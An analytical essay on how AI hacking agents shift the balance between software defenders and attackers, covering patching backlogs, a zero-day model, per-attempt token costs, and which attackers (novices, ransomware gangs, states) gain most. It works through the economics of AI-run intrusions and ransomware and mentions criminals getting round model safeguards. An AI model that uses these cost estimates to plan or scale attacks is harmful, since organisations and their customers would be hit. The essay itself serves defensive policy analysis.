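Defenders pay the same price for tokens as attackers but can often get more for their money. A company can search its own code before it sells a product, while an attacker has to wait for the release. The company also has the source code, but an attacker may have only the finished program. When the company fixes a flaw, one fix protects every customer who installs it.

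### Searching your own code

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month in which nine British government organisations used leading models to search their own published code. They made 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. Some of the flaws would have let an outsider run code or get past a login. The organisations fixed all the critical ones and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

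The £32 does not include staff time. If each finding took two hours to check, one person would need about 20 weeks to check them all. The organisations already knew about some of the weaknesses and had protected against them. The code was also public, so an attacker could have run the same search for the same price.

A contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether AI could fix software flaws as well as find them. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that seven teams built systems to do both without human help. In the final, the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted, and wrote 11 patches for such flaws. A patch took 45 minutes on average. Semiconductor Engineering's *AIxCC 2025* reports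 that engineers usually spend 6 to 40 hours on each flaw.

DARPA gives the average cost as $152 per task, but it counted proving that a flaw exists as a successful task, so this is not the cost of fixing a flaw. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the teams spent $359,000 in total. That is about $6,600 per patch, counting the 43 planted flaws they patched and their 11 patches for real flaws. The figure is this high partly because seven teams were working on the same programs. Language models accounted for only $82,000 of the total, so even with free tokens, each patch would have cost about $5,100.

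### Why attackers may gain first and defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when both sides get better at finding flaws. Suppose a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. A flaw is a zero-day for the attacker only if the defender has not found it too:

expected zero-days = A × (1 − D/N)

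If each side can find 10 of 100 flaws, the attacker expects to have 9 zero-days. If each can find 50, the attacker expects 25, but if each can find 90, the number falls back to 9. Finding more flaws therefore helps attackers until each side can find half of them, and helps defenders after that. Cheaper tokens work like extra investment on both sides, so under this model a dangerous period would be followed by a safer one. A defender who finds twice as many flaws as the attacker, perhaps because of access to the source code, cuts the attacker's peak from 25 zero-days to 12.5.

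Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the same pattern appears in other conflicts, such as invasions, if four conditions hold:

- a point that the defender fully covers is safe;
- the defender can eventually cover every point;
- at lower levels of spending, the attacker can find gaps;
- an attack that fails at every point fails as a whole.

They doubt that missile defence meets the second condition, because a ship's interceptors would get in one another's way. More missiles on both sides would then keep helping the attacker.

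According to a commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, AI tools are likely to follow the same course as earlier hacking software. Attackers used that software, but defenders adopted it too, and it became standard equipment for both.

### Whether the conditions hold for software

The model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, but someone still has to fix it. If defenders fix only a share q of the flaws they find, the formula becomes

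expected usable flaws = A × (1 − q × D/N)

| Flaws each side can find, out of 100 | Defenders fix all they find | They fix half | They fix a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 47.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 | 81.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 90 |

If defenders fix half or less of what they find, the safer period never arrives, and better tools help attackers all the way.

In open-source software, only a small share of findings appears to have been fixed so far. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic had listed 37,966 findings by November and marked 217 of them, or 0.6%, as fixed. The true share is probably higher, because Anthropic had made only a fifth of the findings public and maintainers sometimes release fixes without announcing them. But between September and November, the list grew by almost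 12,000 findings, while only 15 more were marked as fixed.

Most of the delay comes from checking reports rather than writing fixes. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) says each report takes hours to days to assess, while the fix for a confirmed flaw is usually quick. Better reports take longer to assess because they are harder to dismiss. Many describe real bugs that don't affect security. VulnCheck found that the curl project had ruled that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner were not vulnerabilities, although Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings are genuine.

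The DARPA contest illustrates how much patching matters. At the 2024 semifinal, the systems found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. At the final, they found 86% and patched 68%. According to the formula, an attacker with equally good tools would have had usable exploits for about 28% of the flaws at the semifinal and 27% at the final. If the finalists had patched every flaw they found, the attacker's share would have fallen to 12%.

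It is also unclear whether defenders can find nearly all the flaws. In the model, nobody adds new flaws, but in practice programmers add them all the time. A program gets safer only if its maker removes flaws faster than new code introduces them.

Defenders would do better if both sides tended to find the same flaws, since each fix would then be more likely to remove one that an attacker had. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools might increase this overlap. Stenberg receives duplicate reports from people running the same tools, and other people had also found both of the flaws that GPT-5 found in its smart-contract search. But VulnCheck reports that only 4.4% of Anthropic's findings were marked as duplicates. That figure may rise as maintainers work through the backlog, and it doesn't measure overlap with attackers, who don't report what they find.

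Finally, the model covers only attacks that use undiscovered flaws. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* summarises the telecoms company Verizon's annual study of more than 22,000 breaches. In the year to October 2025, attackers got in through a software flaw in 31% of the breaches where the way in was known, up from 20% a year earlier. In the other 69%, they got in by other means, which fixing every software flaw would not have blocked.

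### Record patching in 2026

Large software makers that control their own updates have done much better than volunteers. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026 and 1,093 in November, up from about 100 a month a year earlier, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). Microsoft credits AI with much of the increase. Attackers were already exploiting one of the November flaws, in the email program Outlook. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row*, reports that a researcher found the flaw using Claude.

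KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) counted 5,552 Microsoft flaws by the end of November, 4.7 times as many as in 2025. Attackers had exploited 21 of them, compared with 23 the year before, so the exploited share fell from about 1.9% to 0.4%.

The number of exploited flaws may have stayed flat because Microsoft removed flaws that attackers would otherwise have used while attackers turned the extra patches into exploits, and the two effects cancelled out. Or most of the extra flaws may never have mattered to anyone. Microsoft may also not be typical. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery.

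Cheap searches can also leave customers with a large labour bill. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. At $125 an hour, the bottom of the British consultants' range, they would cost $5 million a week.

### Why defenders can't use agents as freely

In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), David Chismon, a chief technology officer there, argues that AI currently helps attackers more than defenders. He starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal when an exploit works, but a defender's agent often gets no such signal when it makes a network safer, because the network may not be attacked either way.

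Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. As Martin summarises the argument, a failed attack may achieve nothing, but a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect. A person therefore has to approve each action and answer for it. A 0.1% failure rate would be very good for an attacker. But if a defender's agent makes 1,000 changes a month to a company's systems, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing an outage, the company has a 63% chance of at least one outage in any given month.

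The November outages may be an example. Hendrix and Faler cite reporting that links failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the US aviation regulator and others to rushed patches. Chismon does recommend agents for low-risk work, such as summarising threat reports. For other tasks, the NCSC suggests considering how far an action reaches, how predictable it is and whether anyone can reverse it.

Chismon's argument is stronger for live systems than for code. A developer can test a patch on a private copy to confirm that the exploit no longer works and the program still does its job. The DARPA systems worked under similar conditions. AI should therefore help software makers before it helps network operators.

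Old and neglected equipment makes the problem worse. A critic of the British government's plans, quoted by CPO Magazine, cites a study that found that equipment connecting office and industrial networks routinely goes unpatched because neither network's team considers it theirs. Cheaper tokens don't help a company decide which team is responsible, and an agent can't fix a machine that its owner doesn't know about.

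### Spending more on investigations

Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit to $4.20 per question raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9% when Kassianik and colleagues had it investigate two past attacks on a fictional company. The test had just 31 questions, and the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 4.9 points to a gain of 6.9, so the result is compatible with no benefit or a modest one. Some runs also hit a limit on the number of messages, which may have kept the agent from using the extra money.

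The researchers also calculated how much of each model's score depended on spending more than $0.80 per attempt. The gains are in percentage points.

| Model | Gain on attack puzzles | Gain on investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.8 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 10.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | not tested above $0.75 | 4.0 |

GPT-5.5 gained more from extra money in defence than in attack, so the pattern in the DeepSeek result doesn't hold for every model. Opus had little room to improve, since it scored 91.3% within the $0.80 limit. Some models may also have seen the answers in training, since Opus scored 50% and GPT-5.5 scored 55% when given the questions without the data.

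Defence was cheap even with the highest-scoring model, Opus, which got 93.9% at an average of 31 cents per attempt. Defenders could also use models that wouldn't help attackers. Claude Fable 5 refused every attack puzzle but scored 88.4% on the investigations, where refusals affected only 5 of its 93 attempts.

### Whether defenders can patch in time

If open-weight models match closed ones after four to seven months, defenders with early access to the closed models have about that long before anyone can download an equally capable model. In that time, someone has to find a flaw, the software's maker has to fix it, and users have to install the fix.

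Installing fixes takes longer than it used to. In Verizon's data, the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43, and organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those that attackers are known to exploit. If the median counts only completed fixes, the typical wait is longer. The listed flaws are the most urgent, and the data end in October 2025, before the surge in flaws found by AI.

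Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, attributes the slowdown to volume. Abbasi's company, Qualys, supplied some of Verizon's data and sells tools for this kind of work. Qualys counts a flaw once for every machine that has it. These cases rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million over four years. The share still open after 28 days was about 45% at the start and 35% at the end, but the number still open rose from 31 million to 184 million. About 9% of cases had no fix in sight.

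The table shows the total time the steps take, assuming that defenders need 30 days to find a flaw using a new model. In the slower cases, the maker of the flawed product takes the full 90 days that finders usually allow for a fix before they publish.

| Case | Finding | Fixing | Installing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast maker, automatic updates (illustrative) | 30 days | 14 days | 7 days | 51 days |
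| Median organisation | 30 days | 90 days | 43 days | 163 days |
| Average in health care | 30 days | 90 days | 491 days | 611 days |

The health care figure comes from a US official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*. A hospital at that average would still be exposed more than a year after the window closed. The median organisation would finish in time if the lag were seven months, but not four. It would have missed the most recent deadline, because GLM-5.3 followed Mythos Preview in less than five months.

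Once a fix is public, defenders have much less time to install it, because an agent can work out the flaw from the fix, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. Semiconductor Engineering reports that attackers exploit a flaw after about five days on average, while organisations take 43 days to patch. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports an argument that agents can now build exploits from public clues even before an official announcement. Each flaw that defenders find and fix therefore puts anyone slow to update at extra risk for a short period.

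### Policies that change the costs

Early access through programmes such as Project Glasswing gives defenders a head start. This is most useful to a company like Microsoft, which can find a flaw, fix it and send out the update itself, and less useful to a volunteer who receives a thousand reports and has no time to read them. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports the NCSC's warning that searching for flaws could make an organisation less secure if it can't manage what it finds.

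Subsidies can help defenders who couldn't otherwise afford to run the models. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises $1 billion over six months to water utilities, local governments, small banks, open-source maintainers and similar groups. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* notes that this is credits, access and training rather than cash. Spread over 100,000 organisations, it would be $10,000 each, enough for almost 100 long runs on GPT-6.2 Astra. If those runs produced 50 findings that took four hours each to assess, one employee at a small utility would need five weeks to get through them. The training and technical help may therefore matter more than the credits. Paying maintainers to check and fix flaws would address the shortage of people to do this work more directly.

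Governments could also require providers to check the identity of customers who buy a lot of computing, but a single attack needs little. If checks began at $10,000 a month, an anonymous customer could still pay for 59 attacks at the $168 that AISI spent on a typical success on Zero Energy. If prices fell fivefold in a year, the same threshold would then allow almost 300. Checks would catch more of the customers who rent whole servers, since eight chips at $864 a day cost about $26,000 a month. But a gang could divide its spending among several accounts, use stolen accounts or buy its own chips.

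Checks based on what customers want to do look more promising than checks based on how much they use a model. A provider can let anyone investigate an attack and require identification only for writing exploits, as vetted-access programmes already do. Kassianik and colleagues' results suggest that defenders would lose little, at least in investigations. This works only for closed models, so it protects defenders for about as long as it takes open-weight models to catch up.

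Software liability would make companies pay for harm caused by flaws in their products. Suppose a company can find and fix a flaw for $1,000, and the flaw has a 2% chance of costing customers $100,000. The expected harm is $2,000, so finding and fixing the flaw is worthwhile for society. But if the company would lose only $200 through damage to its reputation, it has no financial reason to look for the flaw unless it is liable for the rest. Cheaper searches also make it harder for a company to argue that it couldn't reasonably have found a flaw.

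If such a law made companies liable only for flaws they knew about, they would have a reason not to look for them. Volunteers could not afford to pay damages, but a company that sells products containing their code could, and if it were liable, it might help fund the fixes. Liability for makers would not get customers who leave a fix uninstalled for 43 days to install it sooner, unless it also pushed makers to install updates automatically and support old equipment for longer.

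## Which attackers gain most

People disagree over who gains most from AI partly because they count different things. A novice who goes from no successful attacks to one has gained more in proportion than a gang that goes from 30 to 600, but the gang has 570 new victims. A spy agency that gets into one network it could never reach before may care about neither measure.

### What each budget buys

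A successful attempt on the Zero Energy range typically costs $168. At that price, RAND's budgets of $1,000, $10,000 and $1 million pay for about 6, 60 and 6,000 attempts. Attackers can also run out of time. If RAND's "several" days, weeks and months each mean four, a novice has 32 working hours, a small-time criminal has 160 and a ten-person group has 6,400 in total.

Suppose an expert needs 20 hours to attack a network by hand, as AISI estimates for "The Last Ones", and supervising an agent takes one hour per attempt. A novice can't do the work by hand.

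| Attacker | Budget | Working hours | Attempts by hand | With AI at $168 | With AI at a fifth of that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | $1,000 | 32 | none | 6 | 30 |
| Small criminal | $10,000 | 160 | 8 | 60 | 160 |
| Ransomware group | $1 million | 6,400 | 320 | 6,000 | 6,400 |

At $168, all three attackers run out of money before they run out of time. If the price falls fivefold, which may take about a year, only the novice will still run out of money first. The small criminal and the group will have used all their working hours, so even cheaper tokens would not let them attack more networks. They could attack more if the agent needed less supervision. If each attempt took six minutes of a person's time instead of an hour, the group could make about 30,000 attempts at the lower price.

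These are upper limits, because RAND's budgets have to cover all of an attacker's expenses. Paying ten people Conti's average salary would take $72,000 of the group's budget, enough for about 430 attempts.

### Ten times the money or a better model

How much a bigger budget helps an attacker depends on how often the model succeeds. The table shows the chance of getting into a given network at least once, assuming attempts are independent and failures have no consequences.

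| Chance of success per attempt | $1,000 (6 attempts) | $10,000 (60 attempts) | $1 million (6,000 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 6% | over 99% |
| 1% | 6% | 45% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 47% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, ten times the money raises the novice's overall chance from 6% to 45%. A model that is ten times as likely to succeed on each attempt raises it to 47%, about the same improvement.

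The better model made a much bigger difference on Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded there, while its two successors succeeded in every completed run. With either successor, an attacker with $1,000 would have done as well on that network as one with $1 million, whose extra money would only have helped against other targets. However, GPT-5.6 Sol's chance of success per run may have been slightly above zero. If it was one in 1,000, a group with $1 million would almost certainly have got in eventually, and a novice almost certainly would not. A large budget can therefore let an attacker carry out an attack one model generation before attackers with small budgets can.

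A better model has a further advantage on a live network, where the first failure may rule out a second attempt.

Access to a model can matter as much as its quality. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on the Cybench puzzles rose almost tenfold after OpenAI verified the researchers' account, although other things may also have changed. An attacker with a low chance of success per attempt would have to spend about ten times as much on repeated attempts to get the same improvement. A bigger budget doesn't help if the model always refuses.

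In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) asked experts what would happen if many people could use AI to help build worms that damage data. Worms are malicious programs that spread by themselves. In this scenario, the experts' median estimate of the chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold. The sample was small and the estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that wider access alone can do a lot of harm.

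### Novices and small criminals

Before agents could hack well, a novice could run other people's scripts or rent ransomware, but had little idea what to do when a script failed. An agent can diagnose the failure and try something else. A novice can already buy about 21 long runs with the open-weight GLM-5.2 for $1,000, although that model stalled about a third of the way through "The Last Ones". Novices probably won't be able to break into well-secured networks until an open-weight model matches GPT-6 Astra, which will probably happen in early 2027.

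Novices will still struggle to get paid. In the JadePuffer case, agents did most of the work of a ransomware attack, but the bitcoin address for the ransom may have been invented. Payment matters less to hacktivists, who attack for a political cause and may only want disruption. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, predicted that AI would help novices, hackers for hire and hacktivists mainly with opportunistic information gathering and disruption. The attack on the European Commission caused disruption without any known ransom demand, though the attackers' skill is unknown.

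A small-time criminal already has some skill and mostly lacks time. In the example above, AI raises the number of attempts from 8 to 60, but whether the extra attempts make money depends on the targets. Suppose one victim in 20 pays and dealing with each victim costs $300. Suppose an agent gets into every weakly defended network it tries but only one in ten well-defended ones.

| Type of network | Cost of obtaining one ransom at $168 an attempt | At a fifth of that price |
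|---|---|---|
| Weakly defended | $9,360 | about $6,700 |
| Well defended | $39,600 | about $12,700 |

At the $30,000 per payout that LockBit affiliates received in 2024, attacking weakly defended networks is already profitable, but attacking well-defended ones would only break even at $120 an attempt. If the price fell fivefold a year, it would reach that level in about two and a half months, so for small criminals, access to a capable model may soon matter more than its price. At the 2025 payout of about $5,000, attacking either kind of network is unprofitable, because dealing with 20 victims to get one ransom would cost $6,000 even if tokens were free.

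### Ransomware groups

An established group could already do most of what an agent does, and its labour was cheap. At Conti's average wage, 20 hours of work costs about $210, while an agent doing the same work costs $168 in tokens plus about $10 for an hour's supervision. Under the same assumptions as before, AI cuts the group's cost of obtaining a ransom from a well-defended company by only 13%, from about $48,000 to $42,000.

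The larger gain is in volume. Ten people can make 6,000 attempts in four months instead of 320. If one attempt in ten succeeds and one victim in 20 pays, they collect about 30 ransoms instead of one or two. A group whose threats victims believe can demand $100,000 and make a profit on networks where a small criminal with a $30,000 payout would lose money.

Growth on this scale would create new bottlenecks. The group would have to deal with 600 victims in four months, almost three times as many as the 208 negotiations in LockBit's leaked database. Agents could handle many of the conversations, but the group would still need people to launder the payments. Rival groups with the same tools would also find and compete for many of the same victims.

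Groups that want the best closed models face the same access problem as novices. They can't get access just by paying the list price, though they can afford to buy stolen accounts repeatedly or pay an insider at a company with vetted access. The most likely change in 2027 is therefore many more attacks on companies with ordinary defences, followed by more attacks on well-defended companies once a suitable open-weight model appears.

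### Commercial hacking firms

Commercial hacking firms already have skilled staff, and their customers are mostly governments. The main limit AI removes for them is the time their experts take to find flaws and build exploits. In a 2025 assessment, the NCSC judged it almost certain that these firms would add AI to their products by 2027.

The potential profit is large because buyers pay so much for a complete exploit. One AI-assisted attempt to build a Chrome exploit cost about $100,000 and failed, but the broker Crowdfense has offered up to $3 million for such an exploit. At that cost and the maximum price, a firm would break even if one attempt in 30 produced an exploit it could sell. One failure is too little evidence to tell whether the true success rate is higher or lower.

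Firms still have to make their exploits reliable and replace them when software makers fix the flaws. Cheap AI could also hurt their business if customers start building their own tools. The firms may then gain most from governments that have money but few hackers, because those governments would pay for a finished product rather than an agent they have to supervise.

### States

A leading state-backed group's budget of $10 million would pay for about 60,000 attempts at $168 each, so the cost of tokens doesn't limit it. These groups could already break into most ordinary networks, but AI reduces the expert time each operation takes, which lets a state spy on more targets at once.

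States can also spend money to improve their chance of success on a single attempt. A spy agency that knows enough about a target could build a copy of its network and practise on it. A hundred practice runs would cost $16,800 in tokens, and the failures would alert nobody. The copy is the expensive part, since AISI and SpecterOps spent five months designing and building Zero Energy. A novice could afford some of the practice runs but not the copy.

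A state with its own AI developers may also have models that nobody else can use, while a poorer state may depend on the same open-weight models as a criminal gang. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC considers China the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure and thinks it highly likely that China intends to do so.

The most damaging attacks require much more than finding a way in. According to Constantin, the UK and the EU blamed Russia's security service for an attempted attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025 that could have cut power to 500,000 people. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page summarises a report that describes a catastrophic attack on the US grid as one that leaves around 100 million people without power for roughly a week. That is 200 times as many people as the attack on Poland threatened, and about 10,000 times as much disruption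 as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. An attacker would need to hit many different systems at once and keep them from recovering, and the published tests don't show how much AI would help with that.

### Which assumption matters most

The forecasts for criminals depend on prices, access and how often agents can beat real defenders. Published tests provide the least evidence about that success rate. The table shows how the expected number of successful intrusions in one operation changes as each assumption varies, given the budgets and working hours above.

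| Assumption | Novice | Small criminal | Ransomware group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: $168 an attempt, 10% succeed, all have the model | 0.6 | 6 | 600 |
| Price falls threefold | 1.8 | 16 | 640 |
| Price falls tenfold | 3.2 | 16 | 640 |
| 1% of attempts succeed | 0.06 | 0.6 | 60 |
| 50% of attempts succeed | 3 | 30 | 3,000 |
| Novices succeed 1% of the time and groups 50% | 0.06 | 6 | 3,000 |
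| Only the small criminal has the model, and the group works by hand with the same 10% success | 0 | 6 | 32 |

None of these changes alters the order, but the change in access narrows the gap between the group and the small criminal most, from 100 times to about five. The small criminal would rank above the group if the model still succeeded one time in ten but the group's own staff got into fewer than about one network in 50.

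The gap between the group and the novice depends most on whether skill still matters. If both succeed equally often, the group gets into 1,000 times as many networks. If the group's experience lets it avoid detection while the novice usually gets caught, it gets into 50,000 times as many. Cheaper tokens narrow the gap because the group runs out of working hours. After a tenfold price fall, the gap is about 200 times.

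The length of the open-weight lag determines when most criminals gain access. With a lag of four months, they would have a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra for about 11 of the next 12 months. With a lag of seven months they would have it for about eight, and with a lag of a year for three. But if prices fall fivefold a year, an attacker who waits three months pays about a third less for the same attack.

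These figures are for individual attackers, and there are many more novices than ransomware groups. At $168 an attempt, it would take 1,000 novices to match one group. ThreatRoundup counted 8,427 ARTEX control panels. If each belonged to a different novice, those novices would together match about eight groups at that price, and about 40 if the price fell fivefold. This is a rough estimate, because some of the panels belong to legitimate testers and some novices surely use other tools.

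### The NCSC's forecast to 2028

The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, published in November 2026, looks ahead to 2028. O'Sullivan (2026) reports in *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* that the NCSC thinks it highly likely that Russia, China and other states will routinely use AI in their cyber operations by then. British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" to mean a probability of roughly 80–90%. The NCSC also thinks it highly likely that hostile states and criminal gangs will use AI to increase the scale and efficiency of ransomware, social engineering and the exploitation of software flaws.

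The NCSC expects attackers to use AI mainly to speed up and scale existing methods, rather than hand over whole attacks to agents. If so, people who already know how to attack gain most, because they have methods to speed up. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC judged earlier in the year that attackers will probably use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. Such attacks don't require the best model, so a shortage of access to the best models would do less to stop them.

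Four weeks after the annual review, AISI published the Zero Energy results. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC called them "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to reassess their risk. The results make it less certain that people will keep control of most of the work, as forecast. They do not contradict the forecast, since a model that can run a whole attack in a test may still need supervision against a live target.

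In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC called fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely by 2027 and expected skilled people to remain involved. In the known ARTEX attacks, people still choose the targets and supervise. The NCSC also expected skilled criminals to get around models' safeguards and sell AI hacking tools as a service, which would help novices. ARTEX partly fits this prediction, because novices can use it and a paid version exists, but its developer published it openly rather than selling it through the criminal market.

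### Models of risk and cost

Murray and colleagues, whose work the non-profit SaferAI led, tried to put numbers on the same question. For each of nine kinds of attack, they estimated how AI would change four quantities:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Nine human experts made estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security experts. Each expert, human or simulated, estimated the four quantities for a model that could solve certain tasks on two hacking benchmarks. The researchers then combined the answers in thousands of random draws to show the range of possible harm.

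With the models of late 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. It fell in ransomware attacks on large companies and in espionage by top states. The simulated experts thought AI would sometimes mislead skilled operators or slow them down. The researchers suspect that part of the fall came from how the simulated experts stated their uncertainty. Across all nine scenarios, an attacker's level had no clear relationship to the gain from AI.

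This is weak evidence that skill level doesn't matter. Nearly all the comparisons between skill levels depend on simulated experts, and in the one scenario where the researchers could compare them with people, the people predicted much larger increases, sometimes more than ten times as large. The results for late 2025 are also out of date, since the best model in the study solved 55% of Cybench and GPT-5.5 has since reached 94%. The study's second set of estimates, for a model that can reliably do everything in both benchmarks, is now closer to reality, and the expected harm in those estimates is significantly higher.

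Even in those estimates, the number of ransomware groups attacking large companies barely changed, while the number attacking small ones increased. If the estimates are right, AI will mostly bring more attacks on companies whose defenses these groups can already get past.

The model also assumes that every attacker has full access to the AI's dangerous abilities. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a fifth factor, the chance that an attacker can get that access. If that chance were 10% for novices and 100% for top states, expected harm from AI-assisted novices would fall by 90%, while harm from states would stay the same. In a later discussion, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the SaferAI team said that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation and that it was working on adding evidence from sources such as cyber ranges.

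Google DeepMind's 2025 framework for evaluating hacking ability identifies the stages of an attack that are expensive for attackers and assesses whether a model makes them cheaper. Murray and colleagues, who borrowed the framework's list of attack types, say it draws on real attempts to use AI in attacks, recorded by Google's threat intelligence teams. They found that some of the types, such as phishing, describe only one step of an attack.

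The cost approach helps explain why two attackers can gain very different amounts from the same model. Suppose a successful extortion requires $2,500 of expert labour for the intrusion and a $10,600 payment to a ransomware operator. Replacing the expert with $168 of tokens lowers the total cost by only 18%. For an attacker who has no operator to pay, the same change lowers it by 93%. A model that lowers the cost of an already cheap stage makes little difference to the total, even if it scores well on a test of that stage.

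### The dispute over who gains most

People who expect novices to gain most argue that a lack of skill held them back and that agents now supply it. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations, and Murray and colleagues estimated the biggest increase for amateur phishing. But breaking in was only one of novices' problems. They also tend to get caught and have trouble collecting money.

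Organised groups may gain most because they already have negotiators and launderers, so they can profit from nearly every extra intrusion, at least until they have more victims than they can handle. But their gains may be limited because they could already hire skilled people cheaply, and because the share of victims who pay may fall if attacks become more common.

Others expect states to gain most because they can pay for attacks on the hardest targets and keep trying for years. In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC said that only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential in the most advanced operations by 2027, because of the money, training data and expertise required. The spread of capable open-weight models has weakened that argument, since attackers no longer need to train a model themselves. States could also already do much of what the new models can do, so they may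 gain little from them even if state attacks remain the most dangerous.

Organised groups seem to gain most in crimes committed for money. In the worked example, with the model, a group's successful intrusions rise from about 32 to 600, and a small criminal's from about one to six. Novices probably see the largest proportional gain, which will matter most where they want to disrupt rather than make money. States' gains are the hardest to judge, because their most important successes may stay secret for years.

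Several kinds of evidence could change this assessment. If novices are gaining most, arrests of people with no history of cybercrime should rise, and investigators should find more competent break-ins followed by clumsy extortion. If gangs are gaining most, victims per gang and total ransom payments should rise while the gangs stay the same size. If states are gaining a lot, their spying campaigns should use more zero-days and break into more networks that had withstood earlier attempts.

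Attack reports alone won't establish which attackers gain most, since they rarely reveal how skilled an attacker was. A controlled trial could provide better evidence. Researchers could give novices and professional security testers the same agent and budget, have them attack a simulated network with active defenders, and compare both groups with people who had no AI. Six attempts each by 50 novices would cost about $50,000 in tokens at Zero Energy prices. Murray and colleagues would welcome such trials but point out that they are expensive, can test only existing models, and can't realistically reproduce a top state's attack on an espionage target.
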